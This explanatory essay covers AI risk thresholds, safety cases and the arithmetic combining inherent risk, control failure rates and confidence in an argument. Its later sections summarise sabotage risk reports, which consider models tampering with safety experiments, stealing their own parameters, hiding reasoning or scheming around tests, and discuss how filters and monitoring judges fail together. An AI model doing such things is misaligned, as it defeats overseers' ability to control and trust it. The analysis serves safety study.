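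Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Some companies had quantified the harm. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI set the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but neither company stated what probability of that harm it would accept.

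OpenAI defined one of its capability thresholds, for AI that improves itself, much more exactly. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities. A company that tracks only its model would miss the extra gangs in the earlier example.

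Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. They also took their criteria from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and others. A company that preferred a different approach would lose points. However, anyone can check whether a policy states an acceptable probability, and that finding doesn't depend on how the study weighted its criteria.

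*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes a similar criticism of five companies' policies. The three wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, but spoke only for themselves. None of the policies stated how much residual risk was acceptable or how the company planned to estimate it. One of the five was OpenAI's 2023 policy, which the company has since revised.

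Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute any numbers the companies publish, and think this is largely why companies should publish them. If a company believes the chance of catastrophe is low enough to continue, outsiders should be able to see the estimate and criticise it. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies don't publish estimates because honest numbers would make them look reckless. That may be true, but the uncertainty that Koessler and colleagues describe would also make a careful company reluctant to name a figure.

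The two companies' later standards still describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys a model with high capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases and a safety review before each stage of a model's use, in which the company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". Its replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers make a strong argument that, for example, small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two reviewers could agree that the agent raises the chance of an attack by 5% but disagree about whether that is significant.

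### Who may set the limit?

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

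Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define them. The case for this is strong, because the hospital's patients have no say in the company's decisions, while the company earns money by selling the agent. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept the principle. InfoCom reports their view that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as wanting "informed democratic choices" about AI that improves itself. But OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open how to enforce them and what role governments would have.

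A regulator can set a limit without being an expert on the agent, but it needs expertise to check whether the company meets it. The company knows what the agent can do and how customers use it, while the government has intelligence about criminals and about weaknesses in hospitals. The company's estimate of attacks could be badly wrong if the government didn't share what it knew.

### Can benefits offset the risk?

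A regulator can set a less strict risk limit for more useful technologies. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death using data from aviation, which has good records, with airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as a fundamental scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify.

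The total benefit also doesn't show who gets it. If the agent saved software companies $100 million a year and caused $4 million of damage to hospitals, the benefits would be 25 times the costs, but the hospitals would still be worse off. Some regulators take this kind of unfairness into account. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

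For the worst risks, the question is often how much risk to accept in order to get AI's benefits sooner. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, expects most people to agree that getting the benefits sooner isn't worth even a 1% chance of destroying civilisation. A rough calculation supports that view. A 1% chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll of 1% of the world's population, and about 0.7% of the population dies each year. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, getting it a year earlier would save fewer people than the risk would be expected to kill.

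Getting it two years earlier would save more, so the calculation doesn't show whether a longer delay would be justified. It also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, and assumes that waiting removes the risk. If a delay only reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, there would be much less reason to wait. A company that wants to justify a risk by its benefits should therefore estimate both how useful its system would be and how much safer a delay would make it.

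Anthropic now commits to explaining in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. That gives readers an argument to assess, but the company is weighing harm to other people against benefits that include its own.

### Absolute or marginal risk?

An absolute standard limits the total number of hospital attacks in which criminals use the agent, while a marginal standard limits only the attacks that would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer a marginal standard for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, and an absolute one for new dangers, such as AI escaping human control. A marginal limit should be a number of attacks or deaths rather than a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

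European transport regulators use a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That works if the existing systems are safe enough. But if each new AI agent is allowed to add 0.05 attacks on hospitals per year, 40 releases across the industry could add two attacks per year without any company exceeding its limit.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to an acceptable absolute level of risk regardless of what its rivals do. The first version of its policy, from 2023, had committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely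 enough to prepare for.

The new policy puts conditions on this argument. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise.

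Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Whether Anthropic's argument succeeds depends on what its competitors would do. Pausing would protect hospitals for only a month if a rival were going to release an equally dangerous agent next month anyway, but it could prevent far more attacks if it persuaded the rival to wait or a government to step in. A company that profits from continuing isn't well placed to judge which is more likely.

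Low marginal risk can be a good reason for one company to continue, but it doesn't make the total risk acceptable to the people exposed to it. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. A government that could bind every company wouldn't face the same dilemma, because it could limit the total risk and divide the allowance among the companies, much as in Greenblatt's shared budget.

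## How can the three be combined in one calculation?

A company needs a single figure to check its system against a limit on total risk. The risk assessment supplies the inherent risk, the risk case supplies the effect of the controls, and reviewers' confidence in the argument determines how much to trust the result.

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that, without the company's controls, criminals using the agent would have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills thousands of hospital patients. The calculation counts two of the company's controls, the request filter and the staff who watch sessions. The filter fails to stop 10% of attacks that would otherwise become catastrophes, and the staff fail to stop 20% of them. A regulator has set the threshold at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year.

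These failure rates are for whole attacks, and testing single requests would understate them. If a filter lets through 10% of harmful requests, a criminal with 22 independent tries has about a 90% chance of getting at least one past it.

### From inherent risk to residual risk

A catastrophe happens only if both controls fail:

residual risk = inherent risk × P(both controls fail)

If the failures are independent, both controls fail 10% × 20% = 2% of the time. The residual risk is then 2% × 2% = 0.04% per year, which is less than half the threshold.

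Independence here means that the staff are no more likely to miss an attack that got past the filter than any other attack. That is doubtful. A criminal who disguises an attack well enough to fool the filter may also fool the staff, and a thief with an administrator's password could switch off the filter and the staff's alerts together. Suppose there is a further 5% chance of a shared cause like this, which defeats both controls. In the other 95% of cases, they fail independently as before:

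P(both controls fail) = 5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9%

The residual risk rises to about 0.14%, above the threshold. The shared cause is rarer than either control's own failures, but it accounts for more than 70% of the cases in which both fail.

This calculation adds the shared cause to the original failure rates. If the 10% and 20% from the company's tests had already included it, the residual risk would be about 0.12%, which is still too high.

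The company can also bound the risk without assuming anything about dependence between the controls. Both controls can't fail more often than the better one does, so the chance that both fail is at most 10%, and the residual risk is at most 0.2%. In *R-BED*, Srivastava recommends using such bounds unless someone has shown that the controls are independent.

| Assumption about the controls | Chance that both fail | Residual risk per year | Below 0.1%? |
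|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 2% | 0.04% | Yes |
| A further 5% chance of a shared cause | 6.9% | 0.14% | No |
| No assumption (upper bound) | 10% | 0.2% | No |

The gap between the first and last rows can be far larger with more controls. Suppose ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). All ten fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven real safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that would make one fail would also make others fail. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't provide a number for the calculation.

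*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured dependence directly, using automatic checks on actions that AI agents propose. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other therefore missed it about half the time. If the agent's staff also missed half of the filter's failures, both controls would fail 5% of the time, and the residual risk would be exactly at the threshold.

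A judge combined with fixed rules did much better, missing 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that a control's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other controls. Extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate by 20% but caught none of the actions that a group of three judges had missed. A company choosing a second control should therefore test it on the attacks that get past the first.

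The study's results don't show how the checks would perform against a determined attacker, because nobody in the study was adapting to them. AI judges may also become less independent as they improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

### Adding confidence in the case

Even a careful estimate of residual risk depends on an argument that could be wrong. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore want a safety case to give both a judgment of how safe the system is and a judgment of how confident its assessors can be about that.

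Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to combine the two. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants the chance of catastrophe overall, which also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

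X means that the catastrophe occurs, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is unsound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound and, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For the agent, let c be the probability that the company's argument is sound:

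total risk = c × residual risk + (1 − c) × risk if the argument is unsound

Ord and colleagues consider the last term the hardest to estimate. For a system with controls, the inherent risk is a reasonable fallback estimate, because a cautious reader can assume that the controls do nothing if the company's reasons for trusting them are wrong.

Assume again that the controls fail independently, so the residual risk is 0.04%, and that reviewers are 90% confident in the argument:

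total risk = 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 0.24%

This total is six times the residual risk and more than twice the threshold. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is unsound. Better controls would hardly help, because even perfect ones would leave the total at 0.2%. The company has to give reviewers better reasons to believe the argument, or reduce the risk the agent would pose without controls.

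The confidence it needs follows from rearranging the formula:

c ≥ (inherent risk − threshold) / (inherent risk − residual risk)

The company needs about 97% confidence if the inherent risk is 2%, but only about 51% if the inherent risk is 0.2% and the controls are the same.

| Inherent risk per year | Residual risk per year | Confidence needed to meet 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | None |
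| 0.2% | 0.004% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 92% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 97% |
| 4% | 0.08% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 100% |

The inherent risk therefore determines how strong the argument must be. If a company's agent is weak, an argument only slightly more likely to be right than wrong can be enough, but if the inherent risk is above 5%, no argument can meet the threshold with these controls. It is useful to estimate inherent risk separately because a reviewer who sees only the residual risk can't tell which case applies.

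### How often are careful arguments wrong?

A confidence of 97% means about three in a hundred arguments of the same quality would be unsound. Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often scientists make serious mistakes. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, though only the worst errors lead to retraction. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly rounding and transcription errors.

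Their main example comes from particle physics. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

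The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival under natural cosmic rays. Nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

The chance of a mistake in the reasoning matters most for claims of extremely low risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater than that. If the estimated risk is instead 10%, a small chance of error barely changes the total.

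Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For the agent, the theory might be that its success on exercises predicts its success against hospitals, the model might list the ways a criminal could use it, and the calculation would multiply the probabilities. Reviewers can check the calculation in an afternoon, but nobody yet has a well-tested theory of what exercise scores predict.

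### When is the fallback wrong?

Using inherent risk as the fallback is too pessimistic if the flaw in the argument is small. Suppose the testers were wrong and the filter fails 30% of the time instead of 10%. The controls would still stop most attacks, so the residual risk would be 0.12% rather than the inherent 2%. With 0.12% as the fallback and 90% confidence in the argument, the total risk would be about 0.05%, which meets the threshold. In the collider case, too, the argument was flawed but its conclusion held.

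The fallback is also too high if the company has a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. For example, the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If the agent's company had two independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1%, and the total risk would fall to about 0.06%.

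Using inherent risk as the fallback can also understate the total risk, which is the more dangerous mistake. The same error may affect both the argument and the estimate of inherent risk. If testers underestimated the agent's hacking skill, the true inherent risk might be 6%, and the total at 90% confidence would be about 0.64%. A company that believes its controls work may also sell the agent to many more customers than the assessors assumed. Controls can also create new dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers who add a fire suppression system must consider what happens when it fails. The agent's staff can see every customer's session, so a thief who takes over a staff account could learn about weaknesses in hundreds of networks.

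Since nobody can be sure which of these applies, an assessor should calculate the total with at least two fallbacks: the inherent risk and a higher one. A company that wants to use a fallback lower than the inherent risk should have to explain which controls would still work if its main argument failed.

### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of inherent risk comes from scenarios and expert judgment. The estimates of how often controls fail come mainly from tests in which people try to get past them.

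A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a control fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, and for large n it is approximately:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

According to Srivastava, it takes 29 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

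The company could test each control separately, but it would then need to know how their failures are related. Testing both together avoids this. If the pair stops all of 59 independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that both fail is 5%, which puts the residual risk at no more than 0.1%.

That bound is valid only if the trials resemble the attacks the controls will face. Fifty-nine versions of the same trick provide little more evidence than one trial. A criminal also looks for the attack the testers missed and uses it every time, rather than choosing attacks at random. The 3/n rule is therefore weak evidence against anyone who adapts, and Srivastava notes that a misuse test holds only for the level of effort and the version tested. The attacker could also be the agent itself. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can find and exploit ways to fail that its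 assessors didn't know about, so they can't treat its failure rate as fixed.

Assessors can estimate a control's effect by running the same tests with and without it. In an invented example from Srivastava, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 tests without the control and in 1 of 80 with it. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the control lets through about 4% of the harm. But with so few tests, a cautious assessor would divide the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. This gives 41%, so the assessor would credit the control with a much smaller reduction in harm.

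Confidence in the case is harder to obtain than any of these inputs, because assessors have no large set of past AI safety cases whose outcomes they could count.

### Putting a number on confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a cyber safety case. They compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If it has rained on one in 20 of the days a forecaster said would be sunny, the forecaster can be 95% confident in a forecast of sun. But AI developers don't have such a record.

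Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to part of a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. In this method, assessors first check that the argument is logically valid, then assign a probability to each of the lowest-level claims and combine these to get probabilities for the claims above them. The main claim in this part of the template is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the company would shut the system down within another day.

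The fragment needs seven probabilities. Three measure how well the evidence supports each of the smaller claims, three measure whether that evidence is suitable, and the last is the probability that the three claims together establish the main one. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways:

product method: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

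The product method assumes that the seven are independent and gives about 17%. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound that holds however they are related, but here the doubts add up to 150%, so the bound is zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven would need a probability of about 99.3%, and this fragment is only a small part of the whole case.

A low confidence means that the argument doesn't establish its claim, but the claim might still be true, so it doesn't show that such a system is almost certainly unsafe. However, if a reviewer used 17% as the value of c in the agent example, the total risk would be about 1.7%, and the company would get almost no credit for its controls.

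Barrett and colleagues also needed a way to choose the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's, much as SaferAI's experts do. They replaced the human experts with 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist and policy analyst, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the simulated panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight known objections to the cyber template was to hold up. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the objection that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning in its tests.

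Repeated runs gave similar answers, which makes the method easier to reproduce, but the answers could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, as Yang's judges did, and questions about the news are a poor test of whether the panel can judge a safety argument.

Three other problems proved difficult:

- The claims aren't really independent. The same team and budget may be responsible for detecting an attack and for shutting the system down.
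- A more thorough case can score worse. Each additional claim brings some doubt, so splitting one vague step into three precise ones tends to lower the total. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand, but this makes it more subjective.
- Some doubts are about things nobody can describe. If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, assessors have to estimate the risk from attacks that don't exist yet.

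Barrett and colleagues concluded, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that these numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values. For example, in their fragment, answering the objection that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the objection that managers might resist a shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A team with time to answer only one should probably choose the first, even if it doesn't believe any of the three percentages.

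Progress since then has been slow. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case for their fictional robotics company still too immature for a confidence estimate. Google DeepMind's published case on scheming didn't analyse how much confidence its claims needed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in its main claim or, failing that, which parts of the case it considers weakest. They should form their own view of the weakest parts first, so that the developer's answer doesn't influence them.

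For now, the formula is more useful in reverse, to calculate how much confidence a case needs. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether confidence in the agent's case is 85% or 95%, but can ask whether anyone could defend the required 97%.

### Two related formulas

Financial auditors reason in a similar way. Their audit risk model gives the chance that they approve accounts containing a serious error:

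audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before considering the client's controls, control risk is the chance that those controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss it. Auditors usually decide on an acceptable audit risk and then work out how much testing they need. Suppose they accept 5%, and the client's controls miss half of all errors. The auditors' tests may then miss at most 10% of the remaining errors if the inherent risk is 100%, or 20% if it is 50%. As with the agent, a higher inherent risk requires stronger evidence.

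However, audit risk is the chance of giving a wrong opinion. The auditor's tests reduce that chance, but they don't prevent the client from making errors. It would therefore be wrong to calculate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the agent's residual risk by the chance that reviewers miss a flaw, because the possibility of a flaw adds to the total risk. If reviewers have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, that doesn't make the criminals ten times less likely to succeed.

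*R-BED*, which Srivastava proposed in November 2026, has a formula for the expected loss when a system fails:

expected loss = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

A is the system with its tools and controls, F is a failure, H is harm from that failure, and S is the severity of the harm. Controls mainly affect the probability that a failure leads to harm, by stopping the failure before it hurts anyone. If the agent picks the wrong target in 1% of jobs, 5% of those mistakes reach a real hospital, and each mistake that reaches one costs $2 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per job.

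Srivastava treats misuse separately from failures, and the formula for it multiplies the chance of an attempt by its chance of success against the controls and by the expected severity of a success. The chance of an attempt can change, because strong controls may discourage criminals and news that someone has got past them may attract more.

| Formula | What it estimates | Where controls enter | Where doubt about the argument enters |
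|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, adapted from Ord and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe | Residual risk | A separate term, weighted by 1 − c |
| Audit risk model | Chance that an auditor approves faulty accounts | Control risk | Detection risk, for errors the auditor's tests miss |
| Srivastava's expected loss | Average loss from failures | Chance that a failure causes harm | Upper bounds, or a statement that the risk is unknown |

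Srivastava's formula has no number for confidence in the whole case. The company therefore doesn't have to invent a value for c, but a well-tested control can get full credit even if the theory behind the tests is wrong. If the evidence is too thin for an upper bound, the company must record that it has no estimate, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for zero risk. Srivastava describes the method as unvalidated and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

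### Double counting, many hazards and averages

An assessor can easily count a control twice. Suppose the 2% inherent risk came from tests with the filter on. If the filter stops 90% of attacks, the true inherent risk is 20%, and the residual risk is 0.4% instead of 0.04%. The assessor can prevent this by listing every control, including any refusal training, next to the one place in the calculation where it is counted.

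Doubts can be counted twice as well. In the example, a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats both controls has exactly the same effect as a 5% chance that the argument is unsound:

0.95 × 0.04% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.14%

A reviewer who counts the shared cause twice, by including it in the residual risk and also lowering c to 95% because of it, would get about 0.23%. The shared cause should go in the residual risk if the company can describe and estimate it. The value of c should cover what remains, such as mistakes in the theory and dangers nobody has thought of.

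The example also has only one hazard, whereas a real system has many. Suppose the agent has five separate ways of causing a catastrophe, each with a residual risk of 0.04%. The total risk is between 0.04%, if they overlap completely, and the sum, 0.2%, if they don't overlap at all. If they are independent, it is very close to 0.2%, so the agent exceeds the threshold even though each hazard is below it. When the overlap is unknown, the sum is the safe choice. Adding works only for probabilities and losses, not for ratings such as "level 4".

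Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because the resulting average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one system has a one-in-ten chance each year of doing $10 million of damage, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing $100 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, but only the second could bankrupt a country's hospitals. Averaging only the worst 1% of years distinguishes them, giving $10 million for the first and $100 million for the second. This calculation requires a believable distribution of losses, which is rarely available for catastrophes.

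Srivastava's alternative is a stress scenario, a severe but plausible event that the company must describe in detail without giving it a probability. For the agent, this might be a week in which a criminal gang has disabled the filter and the staff face hundreds of attacks at once. The company must say whether it and the hospitals could cope, even if the average result is good. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because developers don't design the models' internal workings piece by piece.

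The total of 0.24% is also an average. There is a 90% chance that the agent's risk is 0.04% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. More testing might show which is true, so a company in this position has a good reason to delay the release.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Critics can fairly object that 0.24% looks like a measurement when it is a combination of guesses. A paper by Lee and colleagues illustrates the danger with an organisation that has a risk threshold of 0.25, estimates its system's risk score at 0.18, and considers the system acceptable. If the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, the system may exceed the threshold.

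*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people who have to make a decision can't wait for better probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Choosing to do nothing also carries risks. This is a good reason to use rough estimates, but the assessment should still state how rough they are.

The company should therefore put a range on each input. Suppose the inherent risk is between 0.5% and 5%, the chance that both controls fail is between 1% and 10%, and confidence is between 80% and 99%. The total risk then ranges from about 0.01%, with every input at its most favourable value, to 1.4%, with every input at its least favourable. The threshold of 0.1% falls inside this range, so the evidence doesn't show whether the agent meets it.

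A sensitivity test shows which input matters most. Starting from the total of 0.24%, the assessor changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone:

| Input | Starting value | Total at the favourable end | Total at the unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 2% | 0.06% (at 0.5%) | 0.59% (at 5%) |
| Chance that both controls fail | 2% | 0.22% (at 1%) | 0.38% (at 10%) |
| Confidence in the case | 90% | 0.06% (at 99%) | 0.43% (at 80%) |

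Halving the controls' joint failure rate would make almost no difference to the total. Either better evidence about the inherent risk or a stronger argument could bring the total below the threshold. A company could therefore discover, without knowing any of the inputs precisely, that spending its whole safety budget on a better filter would be a mistake.

Changing one input at a time can miss cases where several inputs are wrong together. For example, the inherent risk, the controls' failure rate and the chance of a flaw in the argument could all be higher than expected if the testers underestimated the agent. The assessor should also calculate the total for a few such scenarios, using input values that are consistent with each other.

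If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, disagreement about the exact numbers doesn't matter. If the threshold falls inside the range, someone has to decide how to treat the uncertainty, ideally before seeing the results. A regulator could require the upper end of the range not to exceed the threshold. The agent's company would then have to narrow the range, restrict who can use the agent or keep it off the market.

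## What have published risk reports on AI models shown?

AI developers' published risk reports mostly express their results in words such as "low" and "very low", which can't be used directly in the calculation above. The reports do contain many of the inputs it needs, including what the models can do, what controls are in place and how sure the company is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of these reports since October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of them.

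### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe by acting against people's interests without a criminal telling it to. They call this sabotage risk. For example, the model might tamper with a safety experiment so that Anthropic trusts a faulty safeguard, which a more capable model could later exploit. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

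Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" for safety once a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached, and the pilot was practice for writing one. But Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report, because "safety case" might imply that they were arguing the risk was below a predetermined level. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Samuel Bowman added that in other fields the term tends to imply rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. He still thought people could reasonably call the report a safety case, and he did so in the title of his talk.

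The report estimates residual risk, since it takes Anthropic's safeguards into account. It covers the hazards, the controls and the size of the remaining risk, which are the first three premises of a risk case. It doesn't set a limit for judging whether that risk is tolerable.

Bowman and his co-authors had planned a different argument, based on three largely independent claims: the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, it wouldn't be inclined to, and Anthropic would stop it if it tried. These are the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments described earlier.

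None of the pillars was strong enough. Bowman said current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them or tried to stop them. He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malicious intentions, but couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation made a model depart from its normal behaviour. The control argument depended on monitoring systems that neither Anthropic nor its competitors had fully built.

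The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own parameters or distorting a government's decisions. They defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them into a separate argument for each pathway. Three general claims supported the whole report: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims depend on the model's inability to do something, so they weaken as models become more capable.

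Most of the work on the report consisted of asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. It took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people. Bowman recalled a file permissions problem that no one had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three pathways. This supports the view that writing such a document can uncover hazards, as the offshore oil companies found. But Anthropic published the report at the end of October, too late to inform its decision to release Opus 4 in May.

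An internal team and METR each reviewed the report with access to evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. According to Bowman and colleagues, both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. METR's questions exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about whether training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful plans in its written reasoning. Anthropic changed its training to make that reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

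Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, has put the chance that AI kills everyone over the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is compatible with his judgment in the review because the pilot was mainly about one model in the summer of 2025. Anthropic extended the pilot's conclusion to later models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but a much more capable model would need a new argument.

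### A report on the whole company

Anthropic published a similar sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) widened the question from one model to all of the company's activities, including models that only its staff use. It covers four threats, and the reasons behind the ratings match the kinds of argument used in safety cases:

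| Threat | Main reasons for the rating | Kind of argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | No sign of dangerous goals, little ability to hide them, and monitoring | Trustworthiness, inability and control | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and rapidly speeds up progress | The model is far from able to do this fully | Inability | Very low |
| Small groups making known chemical or biological weapons | Request filters, checks on users and security against theft | Mainly control | Very low but not negligible |
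| Better-resourced groups making new chemical or biological weapons | The model can't yet give such groups enough help | Inability | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

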